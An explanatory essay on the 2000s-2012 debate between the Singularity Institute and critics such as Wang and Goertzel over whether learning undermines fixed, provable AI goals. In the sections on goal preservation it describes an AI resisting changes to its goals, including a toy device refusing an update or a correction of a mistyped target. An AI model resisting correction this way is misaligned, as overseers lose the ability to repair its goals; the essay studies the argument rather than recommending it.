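# Ontological crises and the Singularity Institute's answer to the charge that experience undermines provable AI goals

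## What were the Singularity Institute and its critics arguing about?

An artificial agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its picture of the world with a new one in which the things its goal refers to may not exist. Peter de Blanc (2011) described the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a short technical paper for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit. The institute held that anyone who builds a very capable AI must first give it the right goals and make sure that those goals do not change, ideally with a mathematical proof.

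Several AI researchers outside the institute thought the search for provable AI goals was hopeless. They argued that any system intelligent enough to worry about would learn from experience, and that nobody could determine in advance how experience would change it. De Blanc's paper therefore looks like a concession, from inside the institute, to a criticism outsiders had made for years. Whether it was one depends on what each side meant by a goal and what a proof about a goal was supposed to establish.

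### The institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky became its best-known theorist. In June 2001 the institute published his near-book-length design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which introduced the vocabulary that both sides went on using. "Friendly AI" meant that AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals would produce actions that benefit humans and do not harm them. The term soon also covered the project of designing such a system.

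Yudkowsky thought that an AI of this kind might quickly improve far past the human level. He therefore ruled out any safety measure that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since it would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold such a system back by force. Safety then had to come from the AI's goals and the machinery that acquires and maintains them. A decade later, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2011) described the task as ensuring that a generally intelligent, self-improving and eventually superintelligent system "realizes a positive outcome". Yudkowsky still thought the problem could be solved, but not by simple means.

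Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director in 2012, was its main representative in this argument besides Yudkowsky and de Blanc. He published a series of written dialogues with AI researchers, some of whom disagreed with him sharply. These dialogues are among the clearest records of which points each side would concede.

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired the institute's Singularity Summit conference the month before, and that the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. By then it had also passed its work on teaching rationality to another organisation, which left research as its only focus. Its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

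### The critics

Most of the outside critics were trying to build, or at least theorising about, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. They disagreed with one another about how to build it and did not form a single school of thought.

- Ben Goertzel chaired the AGI company Novamente and founded the AGI conference series. In October 2010 he wrote an essay against the institute's central claim, which the IEET carried, and doubted there that a "provably safe" AGI was feasible at all.
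- Pei Wang, of Temple University, edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt while short of knowledge and resources, and concluded that a friendly AI would owe more to education than to design.
- Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, published one of the earlier attacks. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected among other things that the institute's model of intelligence left out learning from sensory experience.
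- Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly. His doctoral thesis, which he defended in June 2008 according to USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), dealt with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent.
- Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher with an interest in cognitive science, rejected the picture of an intelligent system that a list of explicit goals controls from the top.

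Some of these outside critics had ties to the institute. The 2001 design document opens with an endorsement from Goertzel, who calls it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". In 2008 the institute and Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. By his own account, he directed no research there apart from OpenCog, and he gave up the title after the institute lost interest in the project. He was still an advisor to the institute when he wrote his 2010 essay.

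Legg received the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize after finishing his doctorate, according to Upcoming's event listing *Machine Super Intelligence* (2009). More surprisingly, the institute gave Hibbard its Turing Prize nine years after his critique. He received it at the AGI-12 conference in Oxford for a paper on preventing unintended behaviour in AI, as Hobson (2012) reported for the university in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*. The abstract of that paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, starts from the premise that an AI too complex for a ready-made model of its environment will have to learn one. Since the institute rewarded work that assumed AI would learn, it seems unlikely that its staff had simply overlooked the subject.

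The two sides also agreed on much of the larger picture. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) began with a list of statements that Goertzel had already accepted, including that AGI is likely this century, that it could be an existential risk (one that threatens humanity's survival or its future) or the best thing ever to happen to us, and that a good result will take careful effort. Wang accepted the list too, depending on what "AGI" meant.

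Much of the quarrel had little to do with goals and learning. Hibbard's first complaint was political. He thought that governments and large companies would decide what values the strongest AIs had, and that only public pressure and regulation could protect everyone else. Goertzel mainly criticized what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. Wang objected to Muehlhauser's proposal to slow down research on AI capabilities until safety research had caught up. Agreeing with either side on these points doesn't commit someone to a view on whether an AI's goals can be fixed.

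### Goals and world models

Yudkowsky used a thermostat as his classic example of goal-oriented behaviour. It turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees Fahrenheit and the heating at 72, which steers the house towards 73. The thermostat has two switches and no model of the house, but an observer can describe 73 degrees as its goal.

Now suppose that an engineer builds a cleverer version, whose job is to keep a room at 20 degrees Celsius and which plans how to do it. It needs a *world model*: a set of states that the room could be in, and predictions about which state will follow from each action. (De Blanc's word for the world model is "ontology", hence "ontological crisis".) It also needs a *utility function*, a rule that gives every state in the model a number for how desirable it is. A simple choice is the distance from 20 degrees with a minus sign in front:

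U(T) = −|T − 20|

A room at 20 degrees scores 0, and a room at 17 or 23 scores −3. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each state that might follow by that state's probability given the action, then adds up the results. This total is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest one.

Suppose the room is at 17 degrees. According to the model, switching on the heater has an 80 percent chance of bringing the room to 20 and a 20 percent chance of overshooting to 23. The expected utility of heating is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. Doing nothing leaves the room at 17, for a utility of −3, so the agent switches on the heater.

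Suppose next that the agent learns from experience that the heating element has burnt out, and that the switch now only starts a fan, which cools the room to 15. Switching it on is now worth −5 and doing nothing still −3, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Its behaviour has reversed, although its utility function hasn't changed. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2001 with the example of a mind that wants a sponge to be wet, believes that fire makes sponges wet, and so sets the sponge on fire.

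The example also shows two kinds of goal. Keeping the room at 20 degrees is the agent's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Switching on the heater was a *derived goal*, which the agent adopted only because its model predicted that heating would serve the final goal, and which it dropped when the prediction changed. Yudkowsky called these a "supergoal" and a "subgoal". In his scheme, desirability passes from a predicted outcome to the events that lead to it. If taking an action is worth 14.81 points more to the agent than not taking it, and an event has an 83 percent chance of leading to that action, the event inherits 83 percent of those points, or 12.29. When the agent revises the 83 percent, the event's value changes too.

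The argument was about whether an AI's final goals would change with experience. Neither side denied that its derived goals would. Wang held that the goals an adaptive system pursues drift away from those its designers gave it, while Muehlhauser held that an advanced AI would have a reason to keep its final goals unchanged.

### Fixing a goal and proving it

A *fixed goal* is a final goal that stays the same whatever the agent learns. A *provable goal* is one that comes with a mathematical proof, completed before the designers switch the system on, that the system will pursue the goal and keep it. Goertzel complained that people seldom explained what "provably" meant. He suggested it could mean that mathematical arguments imply the AI is safe, given assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. On that reading, a proof establishes safety only if its assumptions are true, and some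 of them concern the physical world and can't be proved mathematically.

A *proof about internals* is different from a guarantee about results. An engineer could examine the code of the 20-degree device and prove that the program sends the signal to heat whenever the sensor reads below 20. That proof always holds, but the room may still be cold because the sensor has failed, someone has left a window open in January, or the heater is too weak for the weather. Yudkowsky's simple thermostat can also miss its goal while still steering towards it, because on a hot enough day the temperature rises past 75 even with the air conditioning running. A critic who says "you cannot prove that the AI will be safe" may mean either kind of claim, and so may a defender who says that you can.

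In these examples the agent has a false belief about the room, or too little power over it, but "the temperature of the room" still means something in its model. In an ontological crisis, the agent replaces the world model itself, and the utility function, which its programmers wrote for the old states, may be undefined for the new ones. Suppose the engineer defined temperature by the movement of atoms, and the agent later adopts a better physics in which atoms are not among the basic objects. De Blanc used nearly the same example. No one has tampered with the goal, no experience has taught the agent to prefer a colder room, and the formula in its memory is still the one the engineer typed in. In that sense the goal has not changed, but the agent cannot use it to tell good states from bad ones until someone, or some procedure, translates it.

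By 2012 people on both sides had said in print that an AI's knowledge would be imperfect and would change, so their disagreement was about something else. De Blanc had written that an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent". Goertzel had warned that a proof of safety based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics was next revised. Wang told Muehlhauser that even fixed goals cannot fully determine the consequences of a system's behaviour, because those also depend on its knowledge and resources. Muehlhauser agreed that behaviour would depend on both, and that nobody could therefore predict it exactly.

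## Why did critics say that experience would defeat fixed, provable goals?

The critics started from the fact that an intelligent system has to learn about a world it does not fully know. From there they reached at least four different conclusions:

- Experience changes which goals a system pursues, so the goals its designers gave it do not settle what it will pursue later.
- A system with exactly the right goals can still do harm, because in a new situation it may not know something that matters.
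- Any conclusion about how the system will affect the world is empirical. Evidence may support it strongly, but nobody can prove it as a theorem.
- A proof about the system's behaviour in the world would need a formal model of the physical environment, and nobody has one.

Together these claims make up the fallibility objection. A person can hold some without the others. Goertzel, for example, thought designers could probably build an AI that keeps its goals while it rewrites itself, but doubted that anyone could prove such an AI safe.

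Critics had made parts of the argument since 2003, often while making a different complaint, but the clearest statements came in 2012. In February, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) set out the problem of modelling the environment. On 10 April, Wang made the other three claims in a single message to Muehlhauser. De Blanc's paper came out in 2011, so it can't have been a reply to either.

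### How a system acquires new goals

Wang's claim that experience changes goals depends on how a system gets new goals from old ones. He explained this process in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, to which he referred Muehlhauser, and in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), a paper in the AGI-12 conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (ed. Bach, Goertzel and Iklé, 2012). His main example was NARS, a reasoning system he designed on the assumption that it would always have too little knowledge, time and memory.

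Wang called the goals that designers and users give a system *original* and those the system produces itself *derivative*. The system needs derivative goals because no single action achieves something like "to serve people". It derives each one from an existing goal through a belief. If E2 is a goal and the system believes that E1 implies E2, then E1 can become a goal too. But the belief only summarises the system's experience so far, and Wang pointed out that E1 and E2 may turn out to be unrelated or even incompatible.

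NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. The *frequency* is the share of the available evidence that supports the belief. The *confidence* is the evidence available now as a share of what will be available at some point in the near future, and it never reaches 1 because more evidence can always arrive. A statement can also have a *desire-value*, which similarly measures how far the evidence supports wanting the statement to be true.

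Suppose the engineer rebuilds the 20-degree device on these principles and connects it to a motor that opens and closes the shutters.

1. The engineer gives the device its original goal: the room is at 20 degrees.
2. The device starts out in a draughty room. On ten cold days it tries closing the shutters, and on nine of them the room reaches 20 degrees. It forms the belief "if the shutters are closed, the room will be at 20 degrees", with a frequency of 9/10 = 0.9. If the near future means one more day, the confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91.
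3. On the next cold day, the device checks whether the room is already at 20 degrees, and then whether it knows an operation that would satisfy the goal directly. Neither is the case, so it looks for a belief that leads to the goal. The belief about the shutters makes "the shutters are closed" a candidate goal and raises the desire-value of that statement.
4. The desire-value is now high enough, and the device believes that running the motor will close the shutters. "The shutters are closed" becomes a goal with a priority of its own, which the device pursues alongside the original goal.
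5. The owner moves the device to a sunny room. Closed shutters now keep the sun out, and on the next 30 days the room stays at 17 degrees. The frequency of the belief falls to 9/40, or 0.225.
6. The goal of closing the shutters is still in memory. The device keeps no permanent record of why it adopted that goal, so losing the belief doesn't remove it. While the goal's priority stays high enough, the device goes on closing the shutters and the room stays cold.

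The device may eventually stop, because priorities in NARS decay and the system deletes the lowest-priority tasks when storage runs short. New evidence may also produce competing goals. Until one of these happens, though, the device works against the goal that led it to close the shutters. Wang described the relation between such a goal and its parent as "historical, rather than logical".

The simpler planning device stopped trying to use its broken heater at once because it recalculated the value of every action from its final goal. Wang thought that a system short of time and memory could not do this for all its goals. Storing every link between goals, and checking the links whenever a goal comes up, would be very inefficient if it were possible at all. He also saw an advantage in discarding these links, because a goal adopted for one purpose may later serve another. For example, closed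 shutters might also keep out street noise.

Wang took part of this idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 used the term "functional autonomy" for the way human motives that begin as means become ends. Wang called the wider pattern "goal alienation", in which a derived goal may even obstruct the goal it came from. He didn't regard it as a defect that designers should remove. He thought it explained why people enjoy art and games that no longer serve a practical purpose, and why many of the best scientists and athletes pursue their work for its own sake. If designers allowed a system to derive only goals that it could prove consistent with the original ones, Wang thought, they would have a conventional computer, which does what its users literally ask and has no intelligence.

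A reader of a forum post about *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* asked whether Wang meant that any practical method of deriving goals must produce inconsistencies, or that the inconsistencies are desirable. In the book, Wang held both views.

### Did Wang show that final goals change?

In the shutter example, the original goal, "The room is at 20 degrees", is still in memory word for word, but a different goal now controls the motor. According to Wang, an AGI would have many goals at once, and only a few would affect its decisions at any moment. He compared their joint effect to the resultant of several physical forces. The original goals are among them, but they need not be the strongest, and no goal will stay the strongest forever.

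NARS may even lose an original goal. Wang wrote that all priorities decay and that the system can adjust the priority of the tasks its users give it. He described no exception for the goals its designers put in at the start.

Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would have a reason to protect its final goals. Wang ended the exchange the next day without answering him.

Wang supports his theory with a design, an argument from scarcity and a comparison with people. He reported no experiment in the 2012 paper. The argument from scarcity makes it plausible that a system cannot check every goal against its origins, but it doesn't rule out a system that permanently stores a few original goals and checks its most consequential decisions against them. Such a check would still rely on beliefs, some of which will be false. Designers could therefore probably preserve the original goals, but they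 could not guarantee that those goals govern what the system does.

Wang put his hopes in education. He expected researchers to learn how to educate an AI by working with "baby AGIs", much as people learn to bring up children. He didn't believe anyone could prove a theory of education in advance. Education wouldn't guarantee safety either, because that would require the teachers to control everything the system experienced. Muehlhauser said he couldn't tell whether they disagreed on this. The most promising approach he knew of would also have the AI learn human values, and then work out what people would value if they knew more.

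### Right goals and missing knowledge

Wang's next point was that even if the designers solved all of this and the AI kept good goals permanently, it could still cause damage out of ignorance. A home robot that aims to keep a family warm and unharmed might seal the air vents on a cold night, not knowing that a coal stove in a closed room gives off carbon monoxide. Nothing is wrong with its goal, and its reasoning from what it knows may be flawless.

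Wang conceded that designers might be able to guarantee safety by fixing the system's knowledge and resources as well as its goals. But then the system could not adapt, and he would no longer call it intelligent.

Muehlhauser answered that ignorance shrinks as ability grows. If observers know the final goals of a system with a great deal of knowledge and resources, they can be fairly confident that it will achieve those goals. His example was a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang wrote that an AGI might well have more computing power and experience than any human, but this would not make it omniscient or omnipotent.

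Wang and Muehlhauser can both be right. A chess program with imperfect knowledge of chess still beats every human player, and an AI that knows much more than people do might make fewer harmful mistakes than they would. But a video game is a small world with known rules, and the institute was worried about machines that transform the real world, where they would keep running into situations nobody has seen before. Muehlhauser's reply gives a reason for confidence in a very knowledgeable system, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that Wang said nobody could have.

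Wang and Muehlhauser also disagreed over what counts as intelligence. Wang refused to call Hutter's AIXI model intelligent because it ignores limits on knowledge and resources, and he complained that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about such systems. Muehlhauser replied that he meant any system that uses resources efficiently to achieve its goals, which includes Wang's kind. This answers the complaint that he was discussing machines nobody will ever build, but it does little to address the problem of ignorance, because any real machine will have a finite memory and will have seen only part of the world.

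### Theorems and conclusions about the world

Wang thought mathematics could not make up for what the system doesn't know. Designers can build an AI on logic or probability theory and prove theorems within those theories. But whether the AI will be good for people is a question about the world, so even an answer with strong evidence behind it will never be a theorem. Wang still thought researchers could and should make AI as safe as their best judgment allowed.

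Yudkowsky had already given up the kind of proof that Wang was ruling out. In March 2010 Goertzel discussed "provably Friendly AI" in a series of posts on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, ending with *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). Yudkowsky commented that the proof he had in mind would cover only what happens inside the computer's processor, where events are highly deterministic, and would not be "proof of a physically good outcome". Roughly, it would show that the AI tries to maximize a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it preserves this property whenever it modifies itself.

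The words "given its beliefs" allow for an AI that does harm because its beliefs are wrong. The critics' claims about ignorance, empirical conclusions and the physical environment are therefore compatible with the proof Yudkowsky wanted, though they limit its value. Wang's claim that experience changes goals, however, contradicts what the proof would show. If the goals that control an AI's behaviour drift away from the original ones, the AI does not preserve the property in question.

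In the 2012 paper, Wang objected directly to Yudkowsky's suggestion that a true AI might "remain knowably stable in its goals" through many self-modifications. He argued that this would need "an axiomatic system with unlimited resources", because no other system can accurately know what its actions will lead to.

When Wang wrote on 8 April that Yudkowsky's approach had "several serious conceptual and theoretical problems", Muehlhauser agreed. He said that Friendly AI might be incoherent and impossible, and that "it looks impossible right now". He still wanted to work on it, partly because problems often look impossible before someone has the key insight, and partly because it might be the only way to secure a good future. This broad concession did not extend to the claim that experience defeats fixed goals. Wang set out that argument in detail two days after Muehlhauser's concession, and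 Muehlhauser replied by defending the stability of final goals.

### The missing model of the environment

Anyone who does want to prove that an AI will behave well in the physical world has to put the physical world into the proof. A simplified version of Goertzel's notation from March 2010 makes it easy to see where. Let S and E be the present states of the AI system and its environment, and S′ and E′ their states one step later. Each of the later states depends on both of the present ones:

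S′ = q(S, E)

E′ = r(S, E)

The designers want a high value for some objective G, which measures how well things go in the environment over a stretch of time. They may be able to say a good deal about q, since they write the program. But r has to describe everything the AI's actions might set off, including how other people and machines respond. Goertzel thought it best to treat the environment as partly random and not fully known. Nobody can derive anything about G without some description of r. He called the general problem "uncomputably" hard even with such a description, and hoped only that designers could find special cases they could solve approximately.

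A proof can avoid part of the difficulty by making assumptions about the environment, and Goertzel thought this reasonable as long as the assumptions were explicit. But some assumptions are harder to notice than others. He imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000, in which case even an AI with flawless internals would doom the Earth by existing. He also pointed out that in the 1800s someone could have "proved" nuclear weapons impossible from the laws of physics as then understood. He thought a proof that an AI would behave well in the physical world could at best have the same standing.

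Goertzel had been concerned with this for some time. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) lists a 2006 essay of his on the limits that the world's complexity appears to impose on AI friendliness.

Goertzel and Pitt named three "possibly insurmountable" obstacles to a proof. First, it would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. Second, it would require a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. Third, it was unclear whether a proof could hold in every environment. A proof that depended on the properties of a particular environment would require a formal model of that environment, which is extremely complex, and physicists do not yet have a complete and consistent theory on which to base the model.

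Only the last of these obstacles is about the AI's environment, and the other two would remain even if the AI never learned anything. None of them is a proof of impossibility, and Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they would "love to be proven wrong". Their general reason for pessimism was that strong certainty about the future behaviour of beings far more intelligent than us seems implausible.

### Biasing the odds

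Goertzel and Pitt instead proposed nine ways to make advanced AI "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". Several resemble Wang's idea of education. Developers would give the system the capacity to acquire ethical knowledge, then teach it through rich interaction suited to its stage of development. Early self-improvement would go slowly, with people closely involved. Other techniques concern the system's surroundings, such as a community of AGIs that support one another and close links between AGI and humanity's collective intelligence.

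One of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals is to develop stable, hierarchical goal systems. They rejected the guarantee but still wanted the stability that Wang thought an intelligent system could not have. They also recommended building advanced AGI sooner rather than later, while theorists worked on its ethics in parallel, whereas Muehlhauser proposed the opposite. Goertzel and Pitt feared that if the world first accumulated too much technical infrastructure, people with little concern for ethics could rush ahead by brute force.

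Whether better odds are good enough depends on how bad a failure would be, and "more likely than not" is a frightening standard for the survival of humanity. Goertzel could accept that standard because he also rejected the "Scary Idea". In his October 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had found no clear argument for the idea. He had to construct one himself, in which the danger came from a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in the AGI's abilities.

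Someone who accepts that argument will not find it reassuring that the proof is unattainable. A commenter on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang wrote that if building an AI is like bringing up a child, with far more uncertainty about the outcome, then it sounds like a really bad thing to attempt. The commenter thought Wang's argument rebutted the case for spending more on AI safety but gave no reason not to cut funding for AI capabilities. Another reader answered that children generally grow up to be average people, and someone replied that an average person with superhuman power might be dangerous too.

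### The objection before 2011

Hibbard, Loosemore and Legg, whom readers often group with these critics, shared their scepticism about the institute's programme, but each made a somewhat different case.

Hibbard made only part of the fallibility objection. In his 2003 critique, he argued that reasoning grows out of learning, but he did not conclude that learning would lead an AI to depart from its values. In a later exchange, he argued that values can only come from other values.

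Hibbard objected that the institute's guidelines left an AI's values undefined. They described how an AI should learn and correct its own top-level goal, but used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without any rigorous standard. The institute's definition of friendliness had a similar gap. An AI could apply it only after analysing most human minds in great detail, which would take superintelligence, and until then the programmers would decide which values guided its learning. Hibbard expected wealthy organisations to fill these gaps to suit themselves. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) acknowledged that Yudkowsky's newer proposal had removed the undefined terms, but complained that it still discounted politics. He later designed utility functions for agents that learn their model of the world, which suggests he did not think that learning made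 fixed goals impossible.

Loosemore was more concerned with the limits of mathematics. In September 2005 he addressed a long message, *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore 2005), to Yudkowsky on SL4, a mailing list where both wrote, because his earlier attempts to explain why complex systems mattered had caused so much confusion. Elsewhere in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* he wrote that the problems mathematicians can solve analytically are a tiny corner of all possible systems. It is trivially easy to write down equations that nobody can solve. He cited a body of opinion, especially since Gödel, that many of these systems are impossible to solve, not just difficult. If an intelligent mind is such a system, its designers can't calculate in advance what it will do. That is a reason to doubt proofs about any complex AI, including one whose goals never change. But the argument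 also requires every workable design for a mind to be intractable, and a general observation about the space of all systems doesn't show that.

In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that beyond a moderate level of complexity, attempts to analyse algorithms that learn to predict sequences run into Gödel incompleteness, the fact that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In a passage quoted in Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, he concluded that very powerful predictors exist and are necessarily complex, but that mathematical analysis cannot discover them.

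The theorem is about prediction, not goals or safety. Legg apparently tried to go further. According to Nintil, he once thought he had the sketch of a proof that nobody could prove an AI friendly, but it turned out not to be solid. A commenter on that post reconstructed the idea as follows: a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful, which incompleteness rules out. The commenter then pointed out that a mathematician could avoid this problem by proving only that *if* the AI is powerful, *then* it is safe. Had Legg's attempt worked, it would have been a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's programme than any argument about aliens or coal stoves, because it would have applied to proofs about the AI's internal workings.

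Goertzel's posts of March 2010 come closer than any other earlier text to the problem that de Blanc described a year later. In them he looked for a way to keep an AI's goals stable. He called a system "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals over a long period. A reader named Mike Tintner objected that a steadfast AGI is a contradiction in terms, since people can convert from religion to atheism or from selfishness to altruism. Goertzel disagreed, and imagined a man whose only goal is to do what an alien god on a mountain wants. If the god asks for new science and works of art, the man can be as creative as anyone without ever changing his goal.

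His proposed design, GOLEM, had a similar structure. A separate component, the Goal Evaluator, rates how well each possible future fulfils the goal. The rest of the system searches for better programs to run itself, predicts where each would lead, and adopts the one whose predicted futures the evaluator rates highest. Preserving this arrangement is part of the goal. Goertzel conjectured, without giving a proof, that such a system would provably keep its architecture while pursuing its goal if the evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware.

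That proviso about the evaluator worried Goertzel. He thought that preserving a formally defined goal was "probably not that hard" if designers put some limits on how the system could modify itself. The "really hard problem", in his view, was to build a Goal Evaluator that correctly updates the content of the goal as the world changes and new information arrives. The evaluator would have to keep the spirit of the original goal even where the details had to change, and he admitted that the spirit of a goal is "a very subjective thing". He explained in another post on The Multiverse According to Ben that new information can disturb a goal because real-world goals are "typically defined in terms whose interpretation depends on certain beliefs".

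Goertzel suggested that the evaluator could rely on the combined goals and beliefs of living people, who already adapt their aims as they learn about the world. But those people would be talking to a superhuman AI, and it would change what they wanted. He expected the whole system to move away from the original human goals in a direction nobody had predicted.

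## Would an AI protect its own goals from change?

Muehlhauser took his argument that an advanced AI would protect its final goals from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had developed an idea of the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. It has five steps:

1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to fulfil its present final goals best.
2. Some of its actions affect which final goals it will have later. For example, it may be able to accept or refuse a change to its program.
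3. An agent is more likely to bring something about in the future if it still has that thing as a goal.
4. So the agent can usually expect its present final goals to fare better if it keeps them than if it gives them up.
5. It therefore usually has a reason to prevent the change.

Suppose the engineer who built the 20-degree device wants to save fuel and offers it an update that changes the target to 15 degrees. The device can now predict how it would behave after the update. If it refuses, it expects the room to be at 20 degrees on each of the next 100 days, for a total utility of 0. If it accepts, it expects 15 degrees, which loses 5 points a day, for a total of −500. The updated device would give a room at 15 degrees a perfect score, but the current device refuses the update because it still decides using the old formula.

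Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, reached this conclusion through a longer argument. He argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He wrote that this will lead "almost all" of them to protect those functions from modification. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Wang and Goertzel were among the editors of the volume that included his paper, so both probably already knew the idea in 2012.

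In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He wrote instead of instrumental reasons, which an agent has because of what it wants to achieve. He called the goal-preservation argument "goal-content integrity" and applied it only to final goals, not to derived ones.

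Bostrom thought that, for a software agent, keeping its final goals could matter more than surviving. If the engineer plans to scrap the 20-degree device and run an exact copy of its program on better hardware, the device has no reason to resist, because the copy will keep the room at 20 degrees just as well.

The argument applies equally to a bad goal. If the engineer types 30 instead of 20 by mistake, the device has as much reason to resist the correction as it had to resist the fuel-saving update. The institute could therefore use the argument both to reassure people that a friendly AI would try to stay friendly and to warn them that an unfriendly one would be hard to repair.

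### When an agent would change its goals anyway

Both authors allowed for exceptions. Bostrom listed four kinds of situation in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose, two of which involve other agents. An agent may miss out on a good bargain if its partners don't trust it to keep its side. It could then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them inspect the change. Other agents may also have preferences about its goals. Suppose the owner will unplug the 20-degree device if it refuses the update, and the unheated room will then fall to 10 degrees. By the device's old formula, refusing now loses 10 points a day, or 1,000 over the 100 days, while accepting the new formula still loses 500, so the device does better to accept.

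The third kind of situation arises when an agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion. The fourth arises when part of a utility function takes a lot of memory or computation and will probably never affect a decision. The agent then has a reason to delete that part.

This last exception comes closest to Wang's position. But Bostrom's agent deletes something because it has worked out that the loss will hardly matter, while Wang's systems forget things because they run out of room, and they may be wrong about what they will need.

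Bostrom also noted that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. He thought this might often be because they don't know exactly what those goals are, so that some apparent changes of goal are really changes in what they believe their goals to be. This explanation is harder to apply to someone who decides to have a child and may expect to love it for its own sake, although they don't much like children now. Bostrom suggested that such a person may already value becoming a parent, or becoming someone who cares about another person in this way.

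These exceptions don't refute the argument, because in each of them the agent still judges the change by the goals it has beforehand, as the first premise requires. But they do show that an advanced AI with a reason to keep its final goals won't necessarily keep them. Other reasons may outweigh that one, or the agent may try to keep its goals and fail.

### How Wang and Goertzel answered

Muehlhauser first referred to Bostrom's paper on 8 April 2012. Wang couldn't get access to it, but guessed that Bostrom had made additional assumptions. Muehlhauser promised to email him the paper. Wang didn't mention it in the published version of his next message, on 12 April. He accepted there that an AI's initial goals matter, but denied that they would always dominate its decisions.

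A week later, Muehlhauser quoted Bostrom's argument to Wang. The quotation doesn't answer Wang's denial, because Bostrom's agent makes decisions based on its final goals, and Wang was disputing that intelligent systems do this. If closing the shutters has become the strongest goal of a device built on Wang's principles, and someone offers to change one of its goals, the device will judge the offer mainly by its effect on the shutters. Reasoning like Bostrom's would therefore lead the device to protect the wrong goal.

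An AI may never face a proposed change to its goals that it could accept or reject. Bostrom wrote about an agent that considers such a change and decides against it. In Wang's account, every new experience slightly shifts the balance between goals, without the system ever deciding on the shift.

Muehlhauser could have replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent would foresee this drift and take precautions while it still had its original goals. That is plausible for the agents Bostrom mainly had in mind, hypothetical superintelligences that reason far better than any human. He expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise reasons to protect their goals. But an AI that starts with modest abilities and improves by learning would go through a long period in which it could not yet protect its goals well. If Wang was right about that period, the AI might become able to protect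 its goals only after they had changed, and then defend goals that nobody had meant to give it, which the institute would consider worse than endless drift.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about Bostrom's paper during the same weeks, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Goertzel admired the paper's clarity and agreed that its conclusions seemed to follow from its assumptions, but he didn't accept the assumptions.

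Goertzel first challenged Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He cared about what was likely in practice, and proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, which held that a system's intelligence and its goals will be strongly correlated in the actual world. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Goertzel thought that if someone built such a system and connected it to the real world, this goal would probably be subverted and replaced by a "less idiotic" one.

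Muehlhauser said he was still confused about why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it. Goertzel never described how this would happen. One reader of the dialogue also objected to the example of calculating pi, arguing that plenty of people already devote themselves to pi and that designing supercomputers to calculate it draws on many fields of science.

Goertzel's other criticisms were better. Bostrom had argued that certain intermediate aims are useful for a "wide range" of final goals, and concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Goertzel pointed out that this range might not include the goals of the AIs people actually build. This is a fair criticism of the general thesis, but it weakens the case for goal preservation less than the case for Bostrom's other examples. An agent with a modest goal may not need unlimited resources,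 but almost any goal about the future is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps it.

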